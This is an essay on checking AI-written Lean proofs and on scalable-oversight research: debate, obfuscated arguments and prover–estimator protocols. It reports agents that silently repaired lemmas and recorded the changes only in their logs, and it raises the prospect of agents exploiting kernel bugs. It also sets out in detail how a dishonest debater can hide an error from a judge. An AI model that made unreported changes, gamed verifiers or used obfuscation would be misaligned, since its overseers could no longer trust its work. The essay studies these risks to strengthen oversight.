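The system did not send every doubtful case to a person, although 韩 (2026) writes in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that it pauses and hands over whenever it meets doubtful content. According to Nie and colleagues, the agents resolved most defects and conflicts themselves and recorded them only in their logs. The researchers found these repairs by searching the logs afterwards and say they may have missed some. One repair added a missing condition to a lemma, which was correct because the condition held wherever the book used the lemma. But nobody had to approve the change, and a person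 who read only the reported problems would not have known about it. A list of every departure from the sources, like the errata that Axiom Math promised to publish, would be easier to review.

Many of the problems arose from combining different sources. Two books that Feit and Thompson's theorem relies on define the same kind of subgroup differently. One requires a property to hold for every subgroup of a certain sort, and the other requires it for only one. The definitions are equivalent, but proving this requires a theorem, and a reader moving between the books could easily miss the need for it. The agents proved a lemma connecting the two definitions.

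There seems to be a similar pattern within one book. In the sources for which Nie and colleagues give counts, agents repaired 284 of 10,417 definitions and theorems. Two sections contained about a fifth of the definitions and theorems but accounted for two-thirds of the repairs. These were also the sections of their book that relied most on results from other sections. The researchers caution that one mismatch can require many changes, so the number of repairs doesn't measure the number of mistakes. Still, a reviewer with limited time would do well to start with the results that draw most on other parts of the project.

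FormaTheoria also had the problem with added conditions that Axiom Math's staff later encountered. One translated theorem included its conclusion among its assumptions, which made it trivially true, and the agents proved it immediately. They discovered the mistake when they tried to use the theorem in a later proof and could not satisfy its assumptions.

Review catches some of these errors earlier. In one part of a book, reviewers sent back the first translation of 11 of the 14 sections. In a test on ten items, agents translated six correctly without review, nine with review, and all ten when the system had also improved its own review instructions, but ten items are too few to estimate an error rate.

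### Who has checked the list?

No later proof tests the final theorem. Its formal statement in Tau Ceti, the AI-written library, is only a few lines long, but Buzzard explained on Xena in November that it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which are not in Mathlib. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked carefully that Tau Ceti's sporadic groups were the right ones. Axiom Math describes the review status in its repository as the team's own assessment.

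Buzzard considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. A valid proof can prove the wrong thing, but his argument is good here because the formal theorem is that every finite simple group matches one of the groups on the list. If the definition of Janko's 1965 group mistakenly described some other group, Janko's group would still be a finite simple group but would be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, so no valid proof of it could exist.

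The argument covers all 26 sporadic groups at once. Each must match something on the list, and none belongs to the infinite families. If those families are right and the list has 26 other entries, each for one specific group, then every entry must correspond to a real sporadic group. No sporadic group could then be missing, although two could be listed under each other's names.

The proof is weaker evidence that the infinite families are defined correctly. It rules out a family that is too small, because the list would then omit a real simple group and the theorem would be false. But a family that is too large would make the theorem easier to prove. In an extreme case, a definition of "Lie type" loose enough to include every simple group would make the theorem trivial. The proof's length of 43 million lines suggests that this didn't happen, but agents following the published proof might not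 notice an easier route. A smaller mistake, such as including a few extra groups in a family, could also go undetected because the published argument would still work.

People who want to check the statement can therefore leave the details of the Monster until last. They should first confirm that each sporadic entry describes one specific group and that the infinite families contain nothing extra. Lean can help with the second task, because trying to prove that every group on the list is simple would expose any that are not. It can also help compare definitions from different projects. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* mentions a public repository with Lean-checked sizes and proofs of simplicity for fourteen sporadic groups. If someone proved that these match the groups in Tau Ceti, any mistake they share would have to have been made separately in both projects.

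## The Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's release of 722 papers: checking results nobody has read

Buzzard's remarks on the classification come from a longer post on Xena, dated 12 November 2026, about what it means when somebody announces that Lean has checked an AI-written proof. He tells readers to ask four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the claim?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
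4. Does the proof exploit a fault in Lean?

Answering the first question takes someone who knows the mathematics, and the misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem fails this check. Answering the second mostly takes a large computer and some caution. AI-written code could in theory delete the files of anyone who compiles it, so Buzzard put Anthropic's Fermat proof in an isolated environment (a sandbox) before trying to compile it. His computer ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile.

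Software can answer the other two questions. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that Buzzard recommends comparator and its strictest mode, "paranoid". But if the answer to the first question is no, these tools only confirm that the code proves something else.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

Buzzard wrote the post partly because of OpenAI's October release. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. A specialist could easily need more than three hours to check a single paper.

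*OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026), a catalogue of the computer science results, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". By the time of Buzzard's post, a sign error had led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. A kernel catches this kind of error because a step with the wrong sign does not follow from the one before it.

About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code, and for around 38 of them the code does not even *state* the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it would. Buzzard suggests that the company published while some formalizations were incomplete and included whatever it had. He has no reason to think that the other papers would fail his tests, but for many of them nobody had run the tests yet.

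Fortnow's catalogue puts a "Lean" badge on each group of results that has a formalization. The badge helps readers find code, but it looks the same whether the code proves the main theorem or a minor lemma. Readers would learn much more from a table with a column for each of Buzzard's questions, which people could fill in gradually.

### Paper 194

Paper 194 shows what can go wrong. Its title result is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960. Multiplicity measures how complicated a shape is at a point. Under enough magnification, a smooth curve looks like a single line, so its multiplicity is 1 at every point. The curve y² = x² + x³ crosses itself at (0, 0), where it looks like two lines, so its multiplicity there is 2.

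Algebraists describe a shape near a point by a local ring, which is roughly the collection of functions defined there. Lech conjectured that if one local ring is a flat, or well-behaved, extension of another, the larger ring's multiplicity is at least as big as the smaller one's. Paper 194 presents a proof with no restriction on the dimension or on the kinds of numbers involved.

The main theorem in the accompanying code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not Lech's conjecture, so the answer to the first question is no. The other three answers could still be yes. The code could compile, comparator could confirm that it proves the corollary exactly as stated, and every kernel could accept it. Somebody who saw only those results might well report that Lean had checked a proof of Lech's conjecture.

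Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive achievement in its own right. But the conjecture itself has no more support from Lean than the results in the papers without code. A reader who knows enough algebra can see this by comparing the two statements, without following either proof.

A paper can also pass all four tests and still contain a bad argument. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. An AI that translates a proof into Lean may prove the same theorem in a different way. The theorem is then true, but anyone who studies the written proof to learn the method or adapt it to another problem may be relying on steps that no one has checked.

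### When two kernels were wrong

The fourth question was already practical when Buzzard asked it, because Lean's kernel had accepted Ramana Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July. Collatz conjectured that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd.

According to De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), on 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's code to a short proof of "False", a statement that can never be true, and reported the bug. The short proof contained no number theory, so the fault had to be in Lean. The cause was a missing check in the part of the kernel that handles a complicated kind of definition. The developers had made a programming mistake, but the logic that the kernel is supposed to follow was sound.

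Kumar's proof had also passed nanoda, the separately written kernel that Anthropic's team later used for Fermat's Last Theorem. Nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel lacked, but it had an unrelated bug. Its developer had fixed that bug a week before Gopinathan's report, but the copy that accepted the disproof was out of date. To pass both programs, the proof therefore needed a separate bug in each. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

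Systems like Lean store a complete record of each proof so that other programs can recheck it. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026), one of the creators of Isabelle, compares this to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

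De Moura's post, published two days later, contains such cases. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel for other mistakes. It found several, and nanoda caught all of them. These cases show that the two programs mostly fail in different places, so the second can catch errors the first misses. But they came from a deliberate search, so they don't show that a second checker has ever kept a mathematician from accepting a false theorem.

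How much a second checker helps depends on how separate it is from the first. Lean4lean, another kernel, had copied its handling of the same kind of definition from the official one, and had the same bug. The Busy Beaver Challenge had a similar weakness when every decider started from one shared list of machines. According to the release notes in Lean's manual, some of the kernel bugs could also affect Comparator's verdict, unless the user also ran an outside checker such as nanoda.

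### A checker with its own proof

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that very few kernel bugs had turned up before 2026. Then AI models became good at finding them, and people began to wonder whether an agent that could not prove a theorem might look for a kernel bug instead. Breitner had never seen an agent try this without being asked. But because agents were writing millions of lines that nobody reads, he thought the answer was a checker that had itself been proved reliable.

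Joachim Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO, was on leave that summer. On 30 July he began by having Claude build a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. It was too slow, and he abandoned it after a few weeks. What he learned led to con-leche, which comes with a single proof that covers everything it will ever accept.

Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's supervision. The proof interprets each Lean object as a set and shows that whatever con-leche accepts is true of those sets. Con-leche could therefore accept a false theorem only if set theory were inconsistent or the program did not run as written. Hales cites an earlier reason to trust the logic: a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates a closely related system into set theory.

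Bugs in Lean's compiler, which turns code into machine instructions, could keep the program from running as written. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. A compiler bug that affects one program is very unlikely to affect the other, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). Since October, Lean has come with both, along with nanoda and lean4lean.

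This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. But a bug in that kernel would matter only if the proof depended on it. De Moura is more worried about the size of formalizations. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, but one formalization already exceeds 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of more than a billion. The current way of running outside checkers will not work for libraries that large.

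### One line about the zeta function

On 20 November, eight days after Buzzard's post, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had found it with Claude between early October and mid-November. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), Alpöge put online a four-page note and a Lean archive of 175,187 files, which contains about 17 million lines, roughly 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. He decided not to publish a prose version, which had grown past 250,000 pages. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

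For a number s greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. Mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1, and the points where it equals 0, called its zeros, determine how irregularly the primes occur. The zeros at the negative even numbers are called trivial. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the other zeros have real part 1/2.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces Mathlib's version, which takes one line. In words, it is that for every complex number s, the real part of s is 1/2 if:

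- the zeta function is 0 at s;
- s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n;
- s is not 1.

A reader can check this against the usual definition. The second condition should exclude exactly the trivial zeros. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so n = 0 gives −2, n = 1 gives −4, and so on. Including 0 caused the error in Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is necessary here. If the natural numbers started at 1, the condition would fail to exclude −2, and the hypothesis as stated would be false. The third condition excludes 1 because a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib has to give the zeta function a value there that has no bearing on the hypothesis.

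The reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe the project that produced both this definition and the formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, a peer-reviewed paper accepted in June 2025. The project also proved established results about the same functions, including Dirichlet's theorem that a sequence with a constant step, such as 3, 7, 11, 15, contains infinitely many primes if its first term and step have no common factor. A badly wrong definition would probably have made such results impossible to prove. Loeffler and Stoll finished more than a year before Alpöge's proof existed, so they could not have adjusted the statement to suit it.

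### The day of the release

Andrew Sutherland, who had searched for narrow tuples in Polymath8, compiled the whole archive that day, finishing without errors at 16:43 UTC. The main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and the archive's copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one. By about 18:17, Lean's kernel had rechecked every file.

The next step was to export the proof. Lean code can run programs while it compiles, and a malicious file might use this to interfere with the checks. An export contains only the logical content of the proof, with nothing that can run. Alpöge's export was 61.6 gigabytes. Nanoda accepted it in just under 28 minutes, and con-leche took a little over three. Con-leche also confirmed that Alpöge's theorems matched the five statements in a separate file, which contained nothing else and imported only Mathlib.

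This comparison answers Buzzard's third question. Suppose Alpöge's archive had redefined the zeta function so that it never equalled 0. Every claim about its zeros would be trivially true, the code would compile, and every kernel would accept it. But the altered definition would not match the one in the trusted file, so the comparison would fail.

According to Torres, Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon was the second person to compile the code, and dozens more followed. They all obtained the same export file. The Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement of 21 November, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), goes through Buzzard's four questions in order and declares "full confidence" in the proof. By then, checks with both Comparator and con-leche had found that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's.

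| Job | Who did it | What people had to read |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and writing the proof | Alpöge and Claude | Whatever Alpöge needed to guide the work |
| Writing the formal statement | Loeffler, Stoll and Mathlib's reviewers | Mathlib's definitions and one line about zeros |
| Compiling the code | Sutherland, DeDeo and dozens of others | Logs and error messages |
| Comparing the statements | Sutherland and the Lean community, with two tools | A file of five statements |
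| Checking the logic | Sutherland, Rubinstein and others, with several kernels | The kernels' verdicts |

People had to read so little because almost everything that required judgement was already in Mathlib. Con-leche checked about 1.47 million definitions and theorems in the full proof, but only 51,692 in the file of statements. All but the five statements themselves came from Mathlib or Lean. For the classification of finite simple groups, a reader still has to examine thousands of lines of AI-written definitions.

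The first question did need some care for the other four theorems. They include the generalized Riemann hypothesis, but only for Dirichlet L-functions, which are functions related to the zeta function. Mathematicians often use the same name for a conjecture about much broader families, which remains unproved. The formal statement specifies the restriction to Dirichlet L-functions, which a headline might omit.

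Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Claude helped both write and check the proof. The announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, although Alpöge wrote that the cynical interpretation was false. Neither fact matters much here, because Sutherland published his logs, the exported proof and digital fingerprints of the files. Anyone whose computer had about 50 gigabytes of memory could run con-leche on the same export and compare the result.

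### Checks that did not finish

Sutherland's page is also a good status record because it gives more detail than "pass" or "fail". The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean "declined" the proof because they did not support one kind of definition it uses, and the page states that this was not a rejection. A newer version of con-leche accepted the proof. Lean4lean stopped on five files when it reached a step limit, then accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Someone who saw only an error message might have reported that a checker had found a fault.

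The page also showed which checks were still running. Lean's official kernel uses only one processor thread, so it is slow on an export of this size. The joint statement lists it among the checkers that had accepted the exported proof, but Maier writes that the kernel's runs on the full export had not finished by the next morning. The communities may have reported the result slightly before their own checks finished, or they may have known of another run. The discrepancy matters little because the same kernel had already accepted every file in compiled form.

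Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at Waterloo, ran a separate check on his university's servers. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the check finished on 21 November with no errors. His page links to the other verifications, including a dashboard by Bartosz Naskręcki that records who has checked what. With dozens of people running checks, the dashboard also shows where another volunteer would be useful.

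### The shorter proof

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter version of the proof. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original, and a more readable edition has 300,000. The five statements are identical to Alpöge's.

Nobody had to check the statements again, and Sernau's team could delete, merge or rewrite anything behind them. Rubinstein compiled the compact edition and ran comparator in its paranoid mode, and after five hours all six kernels had accepted it. His university's computers did not allow the sandbox, but Sutherland's runs used one and gave the same result.

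The short version also completed a set of checks that had been difficult on the original. It rewrites the same argument, so it isn't independent evidence in the way a completely different proof would be. But an invalid proof would have to get past the kernels separately in each version.

Since the proof could be shortened so much, most of the original 17 million lines can't have been essential to the argument. The rewriting took at most five days, whereas the sphere-packing team gave up on cleaning up a far smaller proof after months of work. But that team wanted code that other people could build on, and a short proof can still be hard to reuse.

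### Understanding the proof

According to Maier, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof on 22 November. The note gives its general idea. Stepanov's method proves an analogous hypothesis for certain curves by constructing polynomials that vanish to high order at many points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this construction. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating it with a long chain of transformations between spaces of highly symmetric functions.

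Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the argument with help from three companies' AI models. The first draft, from 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The guide covers only the zeta function. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to 13 further claims in the language of classical number theory, without fully proving any of them. This is much like a blueprint written after the proof is complete. A specialist could start with any of the 13 claims.

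Torres reports that Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced on 20 November by how "digested" they were. One had a readable proof, and another had a readable but incomplete proof. The Riemann hypothesis had only Lean code, which by this measure made it the hardest of the three to learn from, although it was the best checked.

A readable proof can be much harder to check. On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it carefully for months without settling whether it was right. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models. An expert could at least follow Masullo's ideas and perhaps save some of them.

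The Lean proof is enough for someone who only needs the Riemann hypothesis as an assumption. Thousands of published results assume it, and they can now be stated without that condition. But someone who wants to prove a similar statement about another function needs to understand why the argument works, and recompiling the code won't help with that.

### The Yang–Mills committee

Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the force that holds atomic nuclei together, had no short statement that experts had vetted in advance. The company announced the proof in late October, along with a result in mathematics and one in computer science, and gave each result an outside team of "shepherds". Each team was to understand and verify the proof, explain it, check that it credited earlier work and decide how to release it, according to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?*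 (2026).

The physicist David Gross chairs the Yang–Mills group (KITP, *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*). Its five members relied on Lean to check the logic. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* on 3 November that they were checking whether the definitions and statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one.

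This was much harder than reading one line about the zeta function, because somebody had to decide which conditions a mathematical object must meet to count as Yang–Mills theory. If the list is too short, a simpler object may meet every condition, perhaps a theory in which particles never interact. A valid proof that "such a theory exists" would then establish very little.

The committee found a problem of this sort. On 25 November Douglas and colleagues reported that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them, so OpenAI had constructed the right object. But no kernel could have detected that the original test was too weak. This also supports the Lean manual's advice to have someone other than the solver write the statements.

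They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction depends on. Lean cannot detect this. It records which formal theorems a proof uses, but an agent can take an idea from a paper and write out the argument afresh, leaving no trace of the source in the code. Finding the omission takes somebody who knows the literature. Credit matters to the people who did the work, and it helps readers too, since the earlier papers may be the best explanation of the new proof. OpenAI had already promised, when it released the 722 papers, to improve citations in future.

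The committee kept the material private during this work, and many mathematicians objected. It put the first Lean proof online on 10 November, though Lausson (2026), in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*, noted that part was still missing. Douglas and colleagues defend a short, fixed delay because they think readers should get a proof together with an account of what it does and does not establish. Their findings support this reasonably well, because a reader in October would have had a valid proof of a theorem slightly weaker than the one announced.

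The release of the Riemann proof makes a decent case for the opposite policy. Alpöge released everything at once, and strangers with large computers did most of the checking within a day. But they already had a trusted statement to compare it with. In the Yang–Mills case, outsiders would have had to work out the right tests themselves. More of them could have tried, though, and some might have recognized the uncredited work sooner.

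The committee also accepted that the group that applies a policy of delaying releases should not also set it. It will release what it receives without waiting until physicists have discussed the question more widely. On 25 November it published all of OpenAI's remaining material, marked each item as unassessed and included the problems it already knew about.

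## When splitting a task helps the overseer, and when it hides the error

People could accept a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis without reading it because several kernels had checked every step. Most research has no equivalent of a kernel. If an agent delivers a thousand-step argument that a drug works or that an AI model is safe to release, a person may have time to check only a few steps. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have looked for ways to divide such arguments so that people can judge the whole argument by checking a few parts.

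### Small questions and short debates

Factored cognition is the idea that people or AI models can answer a hard question by splitting it into small ones, each answerable without seeing the rest. The non-profit Ought presented its work on the idea in the talk *Factored Cognition* (2018). The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and two colleagues proposed iterated amplification, a way to train AI on this principle. Beth Barnes, who worked with Christiano on debate, explained it on the podcast AXRP (2021). A person trains a model to imitate how they do small tasks, then solves larger problems by giving parts of each problem to the model. A second model learns to imitate the person and the first model working together, and the process repeats.

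In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI models argue with each other. The models take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner, so each model should learn to expose the other's mistakes. In a first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each picture. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

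*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One model makes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a particular function returns a wrong value. The first model defends the function by tracing its calculation. The second objects to one step, which calls a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the live system runs a different version. A person can then settle the dispute by looking up the version, without understanding the rest of the change.

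Debate could save the judge a lot of work. If every claim splits into ten smaller ones, an argument with a thousand basic steps is only three levels deep, so the judge follows three choices and checks one step. In theory, a judge who can check only short proofs without help could use debate to settle much harder questions, such as who can force a win in a complicated board game. But this result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find the false branch.

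Early experiments in splitting questions among people were modestly encouraging. Ought (2020) wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews and showed each participant only one step, without the review or the other steps. Participants who judged only the main claim did no better than chance. When Ought split the claim into one or two levels of supporting steps, the combined judgements were better, because some steps in the arguments for false claims looked implausible. The method still separated only some of the good arguments from the bad ones.

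The research group EleutherAI tested splitting nested arithmetic problems into steps with GPT-3, an early language model. Working step by step, the model got 66% of the simplest expressions right, compared with 15% when it answered directly. With three levels of nesting, its step-by-step accuracy fell to 17% because one mistake anywhere could spoil the answer, though this was still far better than answering directly.

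### One flaw in a thousand steps

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and each is correct with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The probability that every step is correct is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The argument probably contains an error, even though any particular step is almost certainly correct. To make the whole argument 99% reliable, each step would have to be correct with probability 0.99999.

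Checking a sample doesn't help much when only one step is wrong. A reviewer who reads 100 of the 1,000 steps finds the error one time in ten, and otherwise may feel reassured after seeing only correct steps. To have a 95% chance of finding the error, the reviewer would have to read 950 steps. Sampling works better when there are more errors. With ten wrong steps, a reviewer who reads 100 finds at least one about 65% of the time.

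A second reviewer helps only if the two tend to miss different things. If each catches 70% of errors and their misses are independent, they both miss 30% of 30%, or 9%. If they have exactly the same blind spots, they both miss the same 30%, so the second adds nothing. Even reviewers who never speak to each other usually fall somewhere in between, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose 60% of errors are easy and 40% are hard, and each reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. Each still catches 70% overall, but they both miss 15%. Shared sources make this worse, as when lean4lean copied part of Lean's kernel along with its bug.

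A kernel avoids the sampling problem because it checks every line. If one line in a million were wrong, the 43-million-line proof of the classification of finite simple groups would contain about 43 errors, and a person sampling a few thousand lines would almost certainly miss them all. The kernel would reject the proof at the first error it reached. Sampling is still likely to miss rare errors in whatever people have to read themselves, including the definitions behind the final theorem.

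Debate is meant to spare the judge from sampling steps when there is no kernel to check them all. An opponent who knows which of the 1,000 steps is wrong can point the judge to it.

### Knowing that an argument is wrong, but not where

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of judges who had passed a critical-reasoning test but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. The researchers changed the rules to stop several dishonest tactics, such as evading questions, but had no way to stop another. A dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that the opponent can't locate, even though both debaters knew that the conclusion was false.

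Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with prime numbers. For any odd prime n, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves remainder 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13. A computer can run a similar test quickly on a number with hundreds of digits, but nobody knows a fast general way to find its factors.

Suppose a debater claims that a number is prime when it is actually the product of two huge primes. The debater splits the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but the opponent can't tell which. Whichever range the opponent picks, the debater splits it into ten again. After six rounds, the chance that the opponent's chosen range contains the factor is one in a million.

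Barnes and Christiano think a judge might learn to distrust this particular trick, because searching for factors looks so different from an honest argument. They also give a more general recipe. The debater chooses a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then claims both "A is true" and "if A is true, so is my conclusion". Since the conclusion is false, the first claim is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true. Anyone who is unsure about A can't tell which claim is wrong. The debater then defends each claim in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

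A long honest argument and a long dishonest one can look much the same to the judge of a debate, because every step the judge checks in the honest argument is right and so is almost every step in the dishonest one. When the argument is honest, the dishonest opponent says that it must contain a mistake but cannot point to it.

A commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted that it would always work. An expert may distrust an approach after solving many similar problems, and that experience is hard to turn into steps a layperson can check. Barnes expects the same difficulty in iterated amplification, where a model might split a question into parts that it can't answer.

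Writing out the whole argument avoids the problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols of this kind in which an honest debater can always win with a manageable amount of computing. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI can reach an answer through a short calculation whose human-checkable version is far too long for it to write. The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem could write everything out because a kernel, unlike a human judge, can check every line quickly.

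### Making the author find the error

In prover–estimator debate, one model, the prover, splits a claim into parts, and another, the estimator, estimates how likely each part is to be true. The estimator doesn't have to pick a part to attack. The prover, which made the argument, has to find the error by choosing a part and saying whether its estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on the chosen part until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge. The prover earns a reward for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, and larger errors earn it a larger reward.

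In the example about factors, the estimator can give each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no factor, while still claiming that one of them contains one. The prover doesn't know where the factor is, so it will probably choose a range without one. The correct probability for that range was 100%, so the estimate was off by only 0.1. If the prover splits the range into ten again, the next estimate will probably be off by only 0.01. The prover gains very little, and the estimator's verdict that the number isn't prime is not overturned.

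Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator. They also prove that for any dishonest prover there is an estimator that wins on average, with computing power comparable to the prover's. Their result depends on several assumptions:

- The honest prover knows the right answer to every part it creates.
- The honest argument is stable, which means that a small chance of error in each part creates only a small chance of error in the conclusion.
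- Each claim splits into only a few parts. With q parts, the bound on the estimator's computing includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, which is over a billion for ten parts.
- The person who judges the last part gets it right.

The first two assumptions matter only for honest provers. If those assumptions fail, the estimator can still defeat a false argument, but it may also defeat a true one.

The theorem also doesn't show how to train the estimator. The proof constructs it with a procedure that needs the right answers at every step, so people could run the procedure only on questions they can already solve. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds an equally good estimator.

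The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. Like many mistakes in formalization projects, it came from a definition, in this case the definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and they co-authored the July 2026 version.

### How many errors would change the conclusion?

In October 2026 the same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that writes a social-science paper and defends one of its assumptions by saying that most published studies support it.

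Suppose there are 99 studies, and the prover claims that 66 of them support the assumption. If fewer than half actually do, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false, so a single random check has about a one-in-four chance of finding one. If the prover claims only 50 supporting studies, one false claim is enough to change the majority.

| What the prover claims | False claims if the conclusion is wrong | Chance that ten random checks find one |
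|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies support the assumption | At least 17 | At least 96% |
| 50 of 99 studies support the assumption | At least 1 | At least 20% |
| All 1,000 steps of an argument are right | At least 1 | At least 1% |

In this protocol, the prover loses if the opponent shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to a few parts. Otherwise the opponent picks a part at random, using weights calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that part. The opponent never has to know which parts are false. If every level is like the example with 66 studies, a debate with three levels catches a false conclusion at least one time in 64. Repeating the debate 200 times would catch the false conclusion more than 95% of the time, whereas verifying every basic claim would take nearly a million checks.

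The protocol improves on prover–estimator debate by working for each individual question instead of on average, and by making honesty each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that relies only on people's verdicts can need substantially fewer checks. Better rules therefore can't make fragile arguments easier to check unless they use something more than those verdicts.

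A correct argument loses under these rules if it depends on every step, as all mathematical proofs do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a future protocol could require Lean proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for less exact ones.

How useful this would be depends on how many research arguments are robust. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect such arguments to be common where people combine many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in empirical science and law. Barnes and Christiano were more pessimistic and believed that many important decisions cannot rest on arguments short or robust enough to check. Both may be right about different parts of the same work. The conclusion of a review of 99 studies can hold even if several of them are bad, but a single study, which is what agents will often produce, can fail because of one mislabelled column or wrong line of code.

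### Tests with people and AI models

Most tests have used simpler debates, without repeated splitting. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about science and technology in experiments with 507 human judges. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while listening to a single AI adviser did not help. Guessing would give 50%, so 57.6% is not very reassuring, although by design about half of the judges started with a false belief. Weighted voting among several people reached 65.3%.

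The results for weaker AI judges were mixed, and adding more of them brought no significant improvement. Shared blind spots could explain this, though the experiments don't establish the cause. Discussion could also make the verdicts worse. On panels of similar AI judges, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. On more varied panels, they corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones. An overseer who uses several AI reviewers should therefore probably collect their verdicts before letting them confer.

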